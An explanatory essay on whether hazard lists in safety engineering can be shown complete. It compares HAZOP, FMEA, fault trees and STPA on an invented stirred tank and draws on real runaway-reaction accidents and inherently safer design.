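# Completeness of hazard identification: whether a list of dangers can be shown to leave nothing out, including when AI drafts it

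## How hazards are listed, and what a complete list would mean

Hazard identification is the stage of safety engineering in which people list what could go wrong with a system so that they can design against it. A hazard is a condition or source that can lead to harm, such as a tank of flammable solvent. A scenario is a sequence of events by which the hazard causes harm. For example, a seal leaks, vapour collects, and a spark from a motor ignites it. Engineers make such lists for chemical plants, aircraft and nuclear reactors. AI developers make them too, and usually call them threat models. Much of the later safety work depends on the list, because engineers seldom build a specific safeguard against a danger that nobody wrote down.

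The computer scientist Ladkin (2005), in *Ontological Analysis*, reduced the worry about hazard lists to two questions: "Have you thought of everything?" and "If yes, how do you know?" Any analyst can answer yes to the first, but in Ladkin's view, two of the most common methods of hazard analysis, HAZOP and FMEA, give analysts no way to answer the second. A small example shows why.

### A stirred tank

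One example is a steel tank with a stirrer, which holds an ingredient mixed with a solvent. An operator opens a feed valve to let in a second, liquid ingredient from a supply line. When warmed to about 350°F (177°C), the two ingredients react and give off heat. At 360°F a controller opens a second valve, which lets cooling water into a jacket around the tank to carry the heat away. A thermometer sends its reading to the controller and to the operator's screen. If the pressure climbs too high, a thin metal disc in the vent pipe bursts and lets the gas out.

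The chemists who developed the recipe know of only the intended reaction in this tank. The four analyses below are invented, and show roughly what a competent team with limited time might produce. Each table holds only a few rows of what would be a longer document.

### HAZOP: guide words against a drawing

In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team meets to examine a system by a set procedure. Ladkin traces the method to the Mond Division of the chemical company ICI in 1963. The team chooses a representation of the system, usually a drawing, and identifies the objects on it and their properties. It then considers what would happen if each property went beyond what the designers intended, and records any consequence for safety. Short guide words prompt the discussion. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) lists eleven, adapted from the international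 HAZOP standard: no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse, other than, early, late, before and after. For example, combining "more" with "temperature" gives "temperature too high", and the team looks for causes, consequences and existing protection.

For the tank, the team works from the piping drawing and chooses three parameters: flow, temperature and agitation.

| Part and parameter | Guide word | Possible cause | Consequence | Safeguard |
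|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling water, flow | No | Supply valve sticks closed | Mixture overheats, solvent boils, pressure rises | Bursting disc |
| Feed, flow | More | Feed valve sticks open | Reaction gives off heat faster than the jacket removes it | Temperature alarm, bursting disc |
| Feed, flow | Reverse | Tank pressure exceeds supply pressure | Mixture runs back and reacts in the supply line | Non-return valve |
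| Mixture, temperature | More | Any loss of cooling | Solvent boils, pressure rises | Bursting disc |
| Mixture, agitation | No | Stirrer motor stops | Unreacted feed collects, then reacts all at once when stirring resumes | None: stop the feed when the stirrer stops |

The last row shows how the method can help. A stopped stirrer sounds harmless, so a team that only brainstormed might well have missed it.

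The team's three choices limit which hazards the list can include. A piping drawing doesn't show distances, so nothing in the study prompts the team to ask how far the control room is from the tank. Guide words produce deviations only for the parameters someone has chosen, and Guiochet remarks that the whole study relies on that choice. The textbook grid in Borrelli's *HAZOP* (2015) has thirteen rows, including one for "reaction" that contains the entry "unwanted reaction". The team here never reaches that entry because "reaction" was not among its parameters.

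Adding every conceivable parameter is a poor remedy for missed hazards, because each one adds deviations that the team must discuss. Guiochet applied HAZOP to a robot that helps frail patients stand up. The task of standing up alone had nine conditions, which six guide words turned into 54 possible deviations to discuss. HAZOP has no rule for balancing the risk of missing hazards against a combinatorial explosion of deviations.

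### FMEA: one failure at a time

In failure mode and effects analysis, FMEA, the analyst starts from the parts. For each component the analyst lists the ways it can fail and traces the effect of each upward to the whole system. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), in *Fault Tree Handbook*, a manual from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describe a table with columns for the component, its failure probability, its failure modes, the share of failures due to each mode, and whether the effect is critical, meaning that this failure alone brings the system down. Without the probabilities, some rows for the tank look like this:

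| Component | Failure mode | Effect on the tank | Critical alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water supply valve | Fails closed | Cooling stops, mixture overheats | Yes |
| Jacket drain valve | Fails open | Water leaves the jacket, mixture overheats | Yes |
| Thermometer | Reads too low | Controller opens the cooling valve late or never | Yes |
| Bursting disc | Stays shut at its set pressure | None, as long as pressure is normal | No |

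The disc is marked "no" because the analyst assumes everything else is working. If the failures in the first and last rows happen together, the tank bursts. People normally use FMEA to examine single failures, so the table has no row for that pair.

The number of possible combinations explains the habit. If the tank has six components and each can fail in three ways, there are 18 single failures, which fit on a page. There are also 135 pairs of failures in different components, and 540 triples. If each component is either working or in one of its three failed states, the tank has 4⁶ = 4,096 possible states, of which one is normal. A plant with 100 such components has 300 single failures, 44,550 pairs and more than four million triples. Vesely and colleagues describe a method for pairs, the double failure matrix, but call it feasible only for relatively simple systems. They write that for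 systems of any complexity, attempts to identify all hazards or all failure modes, singly and in combination, "become simply impossible".

The handbook also accounts for failure modes that nobody has worked through. In one example, two amplifiers run in parallel, and each has a 1 in 1,000 probability of failing. Of these failures, 90% are harmless because the other amplifier keeps working, and 5% are short circuits, which disable both. The remaining 5% go in a row labelled "other", which the handbook treats as critical out of caution. The probability that a single failure disables the system is then 2 in 10,000, and half of that comes from "other". This is a sensible way to count unexamined failures, but the estimate relies on experience of how often such amplifiers fail, and the "other" row doesn't identify any specific fault that a designer could fix.

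FMEA is also limited in a way that the counting does not address, since every row begins with a component that has stopped working. The liquid in the tank is not a component with a function, so no row can begin with it.

### Fault trees: backward from one accident

A fault tree runs the other way. The analyst names one accident, the top event, and works backward to the combinations of failures that would cause it. Gates join the levels: under an OR gate any one of the inputs is enough, and under an AND gate all of them must occur. For the tank, with "tank bursts" as the top event:

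- Tank bursts (AND: both of the following)
  - Pressure rises out of control (OR: either of the following)
    - Cooling water is lost
    - Feed valve sticks open
  - Bursting disc stays shut

If C stands for the loss of cooling, F for the stuck feed valve, D for the disc that stays shut and B for the burst tank, the tree can be written as B = (C or F) and D. The smallest combinations of failures that produce the accident, called minimal cut sets, are these two: C with D, and F with D. The pair that had no row in the FMEA appears immediately, which is the main attraction of the technique.

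If the probability of each failure is known, the tree can also be used to estimate how often the tank will burst. Suppose cooling fails once in 100 years, the feed valve sticks open once in 100 years, and the disc stays shut once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, the tank bursts about twice in 100,000 years.

This analysis starts from a top event that someone has already chosen. When the disc works, it sends hot solvent vapour into the yard, which may hurt anyone standing there. In this tree that outcome counts as success, since the tank did not burst. The vapour release needs its own tree, and someone has to think of it before drawing one. Vesely and colleagues warn that a top event that is too general makes the analysis unmanageable, while one that is too specific makes it too narrow. They report that three trees sufficed for the Minuteman missile, covering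 inadvertent programmed launch, accidental motor ignition and fault launch, and that careful analysis of these three took in the whole complex system. That analysis still examined the system only in relation to three accidents that people had chosen beforehand.

The branches also do not include every cause of the chosen event. The handbook describes a fault tree as covering "only the most credible faults as assessed by the analyst", and NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) gives nearly the same warning two decades later.

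### STPA: unsafe commands in a control model

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) was developed in response to accidents in which nothing broke. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose landing legs produced a false sensor signal as they unfolded. This was expected, but the software requirements did not mention it, so the software treated the signal as a touchdown and shut off the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. Every part had worked as specified, so an analyst looking for broken parts would have found none.

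STPA has four steps. In the first, the analysts agree on the losses they want to prevent and on the system-level hazards that could lead to them. In STPA, a hazard is a system state that, together with a worst-case environment, will lead to a loss. For the tank, the loss is injury to people, and the hazard is pressure above what the steel can hold.

In the second step they draw a control structure, a diagram of who or what commands what and what information comes back. The tank's diagram has the operator at the top, then the controller, then the valves, and the mixture at the bottom. Commands run down the diagram and temperature readings run back up.

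The third step is a search for unsafe control actions, commands that would lead to a hazard in some particular context. There are four ways for a command to be unsafe, and the analysts go through all four for each command. For "open the cooling valve":

| Way of being unsafe | Entry for the tank |
|---|---|
| Not given | Controller does not open the valve when the mixture is above 360°F |
| Given | Controller opens the valve while the batch is still warming, so the reaction stalls and unreacted feed collects |
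| Too early, too late or out of order | Controller opens the valve several minutes after the mixture passes 360°F |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Controller closes the valve while the mixture is still giving off heat |

In the fourth step, the analysts build scenarios for how each unsafe command could occur, or how a safe one could fail to take effect. For example, the thermometer might read low, so that the controller's model of the tank is wrong, or the operator might have switched the controller to manual and assume it is still automatic.

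Leveson and Thomas call the four categories "provably complete", with some justification. A command is either given or not, and if it is given, it has a timing and perhaps a duration. But the proof doesn't extend to the entries under each category, which depend on which commands are in the diagram and which contexts the analysts think of. The scenarios in step four are even more open-ended. Seven years later, *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025), a tutorial, lists among the goals of a new, more formal procedure a way to review the scenarios for completeness and find gaps.

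The control diagram also leaves out some of the physical world by design. Leveson and Thomas note that it does not typically capture purely physical relationships, such as how close two components are or how a fire would spread. A control room right beside the tank would appear as a box with arrows, with nothing to show how close it is. For the mixture, at the bottom of the diagram, analysts can include only the behavior they know about.

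### The reaction nobody listed

All four analyses include the event "the mixture gets too hot", after which the solvent boils, the pressure rises and the disc bursts. All four omit what happens if the mixture gets hotter still. Above about 390°F (199°C), the solvent begins to react with one of the ingredients, a far more violent reaction than the one the chemists want.

*T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (Chemical Safety Board, 2009) is the US government's report on an explosion in Jacksonville, Florida, on December 19, 2007. T2 was making a gasoline additive in a 2,450-gallon stirred reactor with a water jacket. The intended reaction, between molten sodium and an organic compound, took place at about 350°F. That afternoon the cooling failed, and the temperature rose until the sodium began to react with the solvent, diglyme. The explosion had the force of 1,400 pounds of TNT. It killed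 four people, two of them in the control room 50 feet from the reactor, and injured 32. In a teaching case on the accident, Willey (2021) describes the reaction between sodium and diglyme as "previously unknown".

T2's chemist had run about 110 test batches in a one-litre vessel, and the plant was on its 175th full-scale batch. The second reaction starts above 390°F, but the chemist reported that the laboratory tests never went above 380°F. When the Board had the recipe tested in sealed cells, the second reaction raised the temperature at 2,340°F per minute and burst the cells.

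"Temperature too high" is a row in the HAZOP and loss of cooling appears in all four analyses, but these entries do not give an engineer enough information to design a safeguard that works. T2's bursting disc was set to open at 400 pounds per square inch. The Board concluded that once the second reaction had started, a relief device of any size with that setting was unlikely to have saved the reactor. A disc set at 75 pounds would probably have opened during the first reaction, letting the solvent boil off and carry the heat away before the second could begin. An engineer who knows only about the first reaction has little reason to choose 75 over 400.

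The omission also makes the fault tree's AND gate wrong. In the tree, the tank bursts only if the disc stays shut. With the second reaction, a long enough loss of cooling bursts the tank even if the disc opens. If one cooling failure in ten lasts that long, the tank bursts about once in 1,000 years by a route that is not in the tree, which is fifty times the rate calculated from the tree.

A second reply is that the imaginary team was careless, and that a HAZOP with the "reaction" row would have caught the problem. Perhaps it would have, since that row would have put the words "unwanted reaction" in front of the team, and somebody might have asked for a test at higher temperatures. But somebody would still have had to run the test, because the Board's own literature search found no published information on the reactivity hazards of this process. A guide word can prompt the right question,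 but knowledge of the chemistry has to come from somewhere else. And once the team has added the second reaction to its list, it faces Ladkin's second question again, about a third reaction or a corroding weld.

Omissions like this still happen, and not only at small firms. In November 2024, a 2,500-gallon reactor making caramel colouring exploded in Louisville, Kentucky, killing two workers. The Chemical Safety Board (2026) traced the explosion to a runaway decomposition of the sugar ingredient. The Board's chairman, Steve Owens, said that the company had not recognized that this reaction could happen, and that the pressure relief system was not designed for it (Insurance Journal, *Kentucky Food-Color Plant Was ‘Catastrophe Waiting to Happen,’ CSB Says*, 2026).

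### Why checking the entries does not help

Let H be the list, and let U be the set of hazards the tank really has. The list is complete if every hazard in U is on H.

By contrast, a single event can prove a claim about one entry, such as that the jacket's drain valve can fail. At T2 the drain valve had failed during operations at least once since 2006, so the entry belongs on the list. An analyst can check every entry this way, and if they all pass, everything on H is in U, meaning the list contains no imaginary dangers. Completeness is the converse, that everything in U is on H. Because each check covers only something already on the list, a list can pass every check and still omit the reaction that destroys the plant.

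One counterexample, on the other hand, refutes completeness outright, and the second reaction is such a counterexample for all four lists.

A list can be checked for completeness if the range of x is bounded. If the tank has six components, each with four possible states, one of them normal, there are 4,095 abnormal states, and a computer can examine them all. "Every x is on the list" then becomes a finite series of claims about single cases, which can all be checked. Ladkin is referring to this when saying that computer science knows how to answer the completeness question relative to certain criteria. But this leaves open whether the bound itself is right, that is, whether the tank has only six parts that matter, whether each fails in only three ways, and whether failing parts are the only source of harm.

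Even where nothing limits the range of possible hazards, a search that finds nothing new can be evidence that the list is complete. Its strength depends on d, the probability that the search would find a missing hazard if one existed. If the search finds nothing, the odds that the list is complete rise by a factor of 1/(1 − d). The odds rise tenfold if d is 0.9 and don't change if d is zero. None of T2's 110 laboratory batches reached the temperature at which the second reaction begins, so as a search for that reaction they had a d close to zero. It is hard for the people running such a search to tell it from a good one, because estimating d requires some idea of what is missing.

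A record of safe operation has a similar weakness. T2 completed 174 batches without an explosion. If the batches were independent and alike, that record would show, with 95 percent confidence, that the explosion rate was below about 1.7 percent per batch. At three batches a week, the company's pace by late 2007, a rate just under that limit would have meant more than two explosions a year. The batches were also not alike, because T2 had increased the batch size by a third from the 42nd onward.

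It is also hard to say what counts as one hazard. A list with the single entry "something goes wrong" would omit nothing but would be useless. Vesely and colleagues separate two choices that every analyst makes. The external boundary fixes what belongs to the system, which determines how comprehensive the analysis is, and the limit of resolution determines how detailed it is. A claim of completeness means little until both are fixed. As a practical test, an entry covers a hazard if designing against the entry would also protect against the hazard. "Temperature too high" fails that test for the second reaction, as the 400-pound disc showed.

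### Three things "complete" can mean

People who call a hazard list complete may be making any of three claims, and the evidence that bears on each is different.

Absolute completeness means that every hazard of the real system is on the list. A member of the public would probably understand "complete" this way. Evidence can refute a claim of absolute completeness, and accidents regularly do. Searches that had a good chance of finding missing hazards can also make the claim more or less plausible. No test or inspection can establish it, because nobody has an independent inventory of the system's hazards to check the list against.

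Relative completeness is the claim that a list includes every hazard expressible in a stated model or vocabulary. A proof or an exhaustive run through the cases can establish this conclusively, and a second person or a machine can check the work. The 4,095 states of the six-part tank are an example, and so are STPA's four categories of unsafe command. Ladkin's own method aims at this kind of answer, starting from a description of the system so simple that people can judge it by eye. An accident that the vocabulary cannot express does not refute the claim. If the model of the tank has no term for a reaction between sodium and solvent, a list can be complete relative to that model even after such a reaction causes an explosion. The explosion refutes the assumption that the model was good enough. That assumption has to be judged on evidence about the world, such as laboratory tests, incident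 records and the judgement of people who know the chemistry.

Significant completeness is the claim that whatever a list omits adds little to the total risk. In symbols, if p(x) is the probability of harm from hazard x and c(x) is how bad the harm would be, then the sum of p(x) × c(x) over all hazards in U but not on H is below some agreed figure. (The sum assumes that hazards do not overlap, but real ones often do.) This claim is closer than the other two to what a plant manager or a regulator needs to know, but it cannot be proved. The evidence for it is statistical and comes from how often comparable systems have failed in ways their analysts had not listed, how much a second, independent team finds that the first did not, and how long the system has run and under what conditions. None of this evidence settles the claim, and nuclear engineers have long disputed whether anyone can estimate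 the sum reliably.

A list can also lose significant completeness without losing any entries. In an example from Vesely and colleagues, an analysis includes events with probabilities of about 1 in 1,000 and ignores events with probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. The omission hardly matters until the designers add a backup to everything included in the analysis, which lowers those probabilities to about 1 in a million. The ignored events are as likely as before, but they now make up nearly all of the risk, and the system is a hundred times less safe than calculated. In their handbook, Vesely and colleagues take a calculated failure probability of 10⁻¹⁶ to mean that the system will fail in some way the analysts did not consider, and with a much higher probability.

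## The view that no list is complete and safety should not depend on one

Many process-safety engineers accept that every hazard list has gaps, and conclude that a plant should stay tolerably safe even when something happens that nobody listed. Baybutt (2003) set out the first half of this view in detail in *On the Ability of Process Hazard Analysis to Identify Accidents*. Baybutt wrote that no method can identify every accident that could occur in a process, because the technical means do not exist. In nuclear engineering, the Lewis report had similarly called completeness impossible in 1978.

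Baybutt founded Primatech, a consultancy that sells hazard-analysis software and advice. Since 1992, US regulations have required a process hazard analysis, often a HAZOP, at plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals. When accidents still happened, lawyers could argue that the analysis team had been negligent. Baybutt therefore had a commercial reason to conclude that an accident the analysis missed need not be anyone's fault. But readers can check most of the reasons in the paper against real accidents, and some excuse the analysts much more than others.

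### Why analyses miss accidents

Baybutt gives ten reasons, which fall into five groups. Some accidents are missing because they fall outside the study's scope. The US rule covers fires, explosions and toxic releases of listed chemicals, so a team may deliberately leave out falls from ladders or exposure to an unlisted chemical.

Teams leave other accidents off the list because they lack knowledge that guide words cannot supply. Companies usually staff these teams with people who know the plant, which helps with local hazards but does little for unusual ones. Even a specialist who knows of a mechanism has to realize that it could occur in the process under review.

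Teams also miss scenarios through errors of judgement. A team may think of an accident and dismiss it because the plant has run for years without one. Operators who have seen the temperature exceed its limit several times without harm may stop worrying about it, until one such excursion sets off a runaway reaction. Teams also get tired and bored. After finding one serious new scenario, they may feel they have done their job and move on to the next part of the plant. If two pipelines look identical, they may copy the entries from one to the other and fail to notice that only one has pressure relief. Longer checklists don't help much, since people tire of those too. Baybutt mentions a 46-page list of supplementary questions that would be impractical to apply throughout a study.

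Baybutt illustrates the difficulty of complex accidents with coloured balls drawn from a bag. Each colour stands for a single event, such as a stuck valve, and each combination of colours stands for a scenario. If you know which colours are in the bag, you can easily list what a single ball might be. It is harder to list the combinations that several balls might show, and harder still to judge how likely each one is when the bag holds more balls of some colours than others. With ten colours, one ball has ten possible results, three balls have 220 possible combinations and five balls have 2,002. Hazard teams have to judge which scenarios are credible, and they almost always do so without calculations.

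Two engineering practices make it harder to list every hazard. A HAZOP team divides the plant into sections and studies them one at a time, so it can easily miss an accident that begins in two sections at once. Engineers also design plants so that a major explosion requires several failures together. Each added failure makes the explosion less likely, but it also makes the team more inclined to dismiss it as not credible, so the worst accidents are among the easiest to leave off the list.

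The last group consists of phenomena that nobody has discovered yet. In the analogy, the bag contains an eleventh colour that no one has seen. A list based on the ten known colours omits only one of the eleven possible single balls, but it omits 1,001 of the 3,003 possible combinations of five, or a third. One unknown mechanism can leave a large gap in the list of scenarios because it can combine with so many familiar failures.

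### Which gaps better work could close

More effort would help with some of these groups and not with others.

| Why the accident is missing | Could better work have caught it? |
|---|---|
| The study's scope excluded it | Yes, in a longer study |
| The team did not know of a mechanism that others knew or could have found | Yes, with specialists, a literature search or laboratory tests |
| The team dismissed or overlooked it | Often, with shorter sessions, outside reviewers and records of past upsets |
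| Too many events had to combine | Sometimes, with a computer to work through the combinations |
| Nobody had discovered the mechanism | Only if someone had discovered it first |

Baybutt's later work puts more of the blame on the quality of the studies. Primatech's *Completeness of Scenario Identification in PHA* (2018), which summarizes a longer journal paper, lists three kinds of limit: technical constraints in the methods, the behaviour of people in the sessions, and poor quality control, including incompetent team members and tight budgets. Because two of the three concern how well people do the work, a company cannot fairly excuse a poor list by saying that no list can be perfect. According to the summary, studies "may be seriously deficient" because few people recognize how much these factors matter.

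People can also easily mistake a mechanism the team didn't know for one that nobody could have known. Laboratory tests were enough to reveal both T2's unpublished second reaction and the decomposition behind the caramel-colouring explosion in Louisville. The Chemical Safety Board's *Givaudan Second Investigation Update* (2025) reports that tests found strong heat-producing reactions within the reactor's normal operating limits. The sugar ingredient decomposed even when the testers heated it alone, and the gas it gave off still had a pressure of 419 pounds per square inch after the sample had cooled. A mechanism that an ordinary laboratory test reveals belongs in the second row of the table.

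The release at Seveso in Italy in 1976 is a better candidate for the last row. A chemical reactor, shut down for the weekend partway through a batch, burst its disc about six and a half hours later and spread dioxin, a highly toxic by-product, over about 1,800 hectares. According to Hailwood (2016), in *Seveso*, the cause puzzled investigators because the runaway reaction starts at about 220°C, but the last known temperature of the mixture was no higher than 185°C. An explanation came only in 1981. Steam had heated the empty upper walls of the reactor to about 300°C, and with the stirrer off, those walls radiated enough heat to bring a thin layer at the surface of the liquid to 220–230°C. No team in 1976 could have looked this mechanism up. Yet the operating instructions said never to leave a batch in that half-finished state, and following them would have prevented the accident even if the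 operators didn't understand the mechanism.

The sociologist John Downer calls failures of this kind "epistemic accidents", meaning accidents that result from a false belief that experts had good reason to hold. In *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, Downer (2019) gives the example of Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost part of its fuselage over Hawaii in 1988. Its designers had misunderstood how aluminium fatigues under a specific combination of manufacturing flaws, rivet layout and salty air. Neither their experiments nor the safety tests had included that combination.

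Downer argues that such accidents must exist. A test can control only a finite number of factors, while the number that might matter has no limit, so every test rests on an assumption about which factors are relevant. Another test can check that assumption, but it will rest on assumptions of its own. If some accidents result from false beliefs about how a system works, and even the best-supported beliefs might be false, then some accidents will escape every analysis. The argument is sound, but it doesn't show how common these accidents are. Downer accepts that engineers can greatly reduce the number of accidents, and points out that once they understand an epistemic accident, they can avoid repeating it.

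### Whether a whole-system analysis would do better

Some engineers who share Baybutt's low opinion of the usual methods expect more from a different kind of analysis. Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017), in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, call hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment. They write that HAZOP and FMEA do not guarantee completeness, and that attempts to automate part of HAZOP have not been fully satisfactory. One difficulty they list is the quality of the human imagination on which both methods rely. But they write that only a system approach can provide completeness on "plant, people, and procedures".

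Two of the co-authors, Hans Pasman and William Rogers, explained this hope in more detail in a conference paper, *HAZOP: Our Primary Guide in the Land of Process Risks*. They favour STPA and Blended Hazid, which combines HAZOP with FMEA. Analysts using Blended Hazid record triplets of a cause, a deviation and an effect. Analysing a plant produces thousands of triplets. A computer links these into chains that may run through several sections of the plant, which directly addresses the problem of the coloured balls.

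There was little evidence for this hope at the time. Pasman and Rogers warned that analysts who apply STPA from the bottom up, starting with small components, easily get lost in the details, and that the software to help them did not yet exist. Developers of one earlier automated HAZOP system reported that only about 10 to 30 percent of the scenarios it produced were correct and useful. Developers of other systems claimed much better results, but nobody had compared the systems on the same plant.

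A whole-system analysis could well catch accidents that fall between company departments or sections of a drawing, and it can ensure that analysts consider people and procedures as well as equipment. But analysts still have to describe the plant's chemistry, and the people at Seveso would not have learned from STPA or Blended Hazid that a hot, dry wall could ignite the mixture. Cameron and colleagues may be right if "completeness" means that the analysis covers every kind of source, but if it means that no hazard is missing, Baybutt's last reason applies to their method too.

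### Designing for what is not on the list

Trevor Kletz, a chemical engineer who was at ICI when its engineers developed HAZOP, became better known for arguing that engineers should need it less. He wrote in *Inherently Safer Plants* that engineers usually identify hazards and then add equipment to control them, whereas an inherently safer plant avoids the hazards. His slogan was "what you don't have, can't leak". The idea gained support after a 1974 explosion at Flixborough in England, at a plant that held a large stock of hot, flammable liquid under pressure. Most of the liquid was there because only a little reacted on each pass and the rest had to be recirculated.

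Writing for the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2012), the engineer Dennis Hendershot divides the approach into four strategies: substituting a less hazardous material, keeping less of the hazardous material, using it under milder conditions, and simplifying the plant. The approach is much older than the chemical industry. AIChE's *Apply Inherently Safer Design Concepts to Existing Facilities* gives the example of a village built on high ground, which needs no dikes to keep the river out.

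For the stirred tank, the simplest measure is to hold a smaller amount of reactive material. One way is to feed the second ingredient slowly, so that it reacts as it arrives and little builds up. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *How to Prevent Runaway Reactions* (1999) describes slow or stepwise feeding as the preferred practice in making one kind of resin. Suppose that a full charge reacting all at once would heat the mixture by 400°F, and that no more than 5 percent of the charge is ever in the tank unreacted. If the cooling fails and the feed stops, the mixture can heat up by at most 20°F, from 350°F to 370°F. The second reaction begins at 390°F, so it doesn't start, even though nobody on the team has heard of it. This is true whatever caused the cooling to fail.

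This protection works only while the feed is reacting. Hailwood describes a 1993 release at a Hoechst plant in Frankfurt-Griesheim, where operators charged a reactor without running the stirrer. The ingredients did not react as expected. When someone started the stirrer about two hours later, they reacted all at once, and almost ten tonnes of a suspected carcinogen escaped.

The other way is to use a smaller batch, which limits the energy of every reaction in the tank, known or unknown. With a tenth of the material, the T2 explosion would have had the force of about 140 pounds of TNT instead of 1,400. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows roughly with the cube root of its energy, so the damage would have reached a little under half as far. An explosion of that size could still wreck an ordinary building 50 feet away. The control room would also have to move, in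 line with another of Kletz's maxims, "People who are not there cannot be killed" (quoted in The Chemical Engineer's *Words from the Wise*, 2022).

With smaller batches, the company must run ten times as many to make the same amount of product, which gives operators ten times as many chances to make a mistake. Hendershot cautions that a design is inherently safer only with respect to particular hazards, and that a change made to reduce one hazard may increase another or create a new one. Sometimes the hazardous property is also what makes the product useful, as with the flammability of gasoline.

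### Margins, layers and when to stop

When engineers can't remove a hazard, they leave a margin for error. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 can carry twice the greatest load its designers expect. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, reports that standard accounts of structural engineering give five reasons for such factors: heavier loads than expected, weaker materials, imperfect theory, human error and "possibly unknown failure mechanisms". Hansson, a philosopher, distinguishes risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't know them or may not even know the possible outcomes. Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, list 24 principles that engineers use and argue that this distinction helps to make sense of them. Many of these precautions would look wasteful if calculations covered everything. However, a safety factor of 2 protects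 a bridge from an unknown mechanism only if the mechanism removes less than half of the bridge's strength.

Engineers also arrange barriers in series, a practice called defence in depth. Hansson's example is the Swedish plan for nuclear waste, which puts the waste in copper canisters, surrounds the canisters with clay and buries them deep in rock. The usual standards of probabilistic analysis would not require all of these barriers, but if the copper fails for a reason that no one included in the calculation, the clay may still hold the waste.

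Hansson then imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing design for an unsinkable ship. The calculated probability of sinking is so low that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per life saved, and the same money could save far more people elsewhere. Hansson would still install the lifeboats, because the calculation may be wrong. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue that a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink.

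Regulators, particularly in Britain, use the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. A company following this principle reduces risk until further reduction is no longer reasonably practicable, then accepts the risk that remains. Baybutt includes in this remaining risk the accidents that were not practicable to identify.

ALARP is hard to reconcile with Hansson's lifeboat example. To decide whether a precaution is worth its cost, a company has to estimate roughly how much risk it removes, and the estimate usually covers only listed hazards. An engineer who followed that estimate strictly would leave the lifeboats off a ship thought to be unsinkable. For ALARP to protect against unlisted hazards, the company has to assume that general precautions have some benefit it cannot calculate, and ALARP doesn't specify how much.

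On this view, the analysis should also be repeated for as long as the plant runs. Pasman and Rogers report a tendency to require a new HAZOP every five years, and consider it crucial to study near misses and upsets in between, both to find scenarios the team overlooked and to catch new ones as the plant changes. *Runaway reactions. Part 2 Causes of Accidents in selected CSB case histories*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes a company that had been feeding an ingredient gradually, then switched to charging everything at once and increased the batch size, without a formal review. Its pressure-relief discs were too small for either of two foreseeable runaway reactions.

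### Barriers that fail together

The main objection to this view is that engineers design barriers against hazards they have thought of, so if the list misses a hazard, the defences will too. Britain's Health and Safety Executive gives a clear example in *Icmesa chemical company, Seveso, Italy. 10th July 1976*. The reactor at Seveso had a bursting disc, but its designers had set it at 3.5 bar to guard against excess pressure in the compressed air that moved materials into the reactor. A disc with a lower setting would have opened at a lower and less dangerous temperature. T2's disc failed to protect the plant in the same way.

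Several barriers can also fail for one shared reason, which engineers call a common cause. Dulac and colleagues describe an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines on one flight because mechanics had left the sealing rings off the same part of each engine. If each of three barriers fails once in every 100 times it is needed, and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million times. If one failure in ten instead has a cause that disables all three, they fail together about once in 1,000 times. Adding a fourth barrier with the same weakness would barely change that figure. Independence is also hard to establish for causes that nobody has listed, because an engineer can separate the power supplies of two pumps only after recognizing that both depend on electricity.

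A mistaken belief can be a common cause too. The flood defences at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan performed as designed in 2011, but the tsunami was larger than the designers had thought possible. According to Downer, inspection could not reveal the mistake, because regulators assessed the defences with models that used the same assumption about earthquakes. Downer concedes that seismology may have advanced by the time of the accident, in which case the operators could have known that the assumption was wrong.

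Extra barriers may introduce new hazards. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added as a safety feature broke off inside the Fermi reactor in Michigan and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac and colleagues conclude that duplicating equipment protects against random failures but not against design errors. They rank duplication among the least effective ways to make a system safe, well behind removing the hazard.

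### When a limit on the harm is enough

Defenders of the view can reply that a barrier does not always need a correct list of causes. Sometimes it needs only an upper bound on the harm. The number of lifeboat seats depends on how many people are aboard, whether the ship hits ice or catches fire. (Lifeboats do assume that the ship sinks slowly enough for people to board them.)

Conservation of energy gives such a bound for the tank. If m is the mass of material that can react, and q is the most energy a kilogram of it could release in any reaction, no accident in the tank can release more than m × q. A chemist can estimate q from the mixture's composition by comparing the mixture with the most stable products it could form. The chemist doesn't need to know which reactions would form them, so the estimate covers the second reaction and any third one. An engineer can then choose a batch size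 and a distance to the control room that keep people safe even if all that energy is released at once.

The bound is reliable only if m includes everything that could contribute to the accident. T2's reactor held molten sodium inside a jacket of water, and sodium reacts violently with water to give off hydrogen, which burns in air. A calculation that counted only what was inside the reactor's inner wall would be too low. A calculation that counted only one tank in a row of ten would also be too low if an explosion in that tank could set off the others.

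The bound must also be on the right quantity. A limit on energy would have helped little at Seveso, where a small amount of dioxin caused the harm. A large enough vessel to catch whatever came out of the vent would have worked, even if nobody understood the danger posed by the hot wall. The manufacturer of the bursting disc had recommended a second receiver for toxic materials, but the company never fitted one.

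In a few cases, a material's physical properties limit the danger. Kletz gives the example of waterworks that control acidity with carbon dioxide instead of sulphuric acid. A stuck valve cannot overdose the water, because the excess gas doesn't dissolve. At Fukushima, by contrast, nothing in the design limited the height of the sea. The designers relied on a maximum predicted from the seismology of the time, and such predictions can be wrong.

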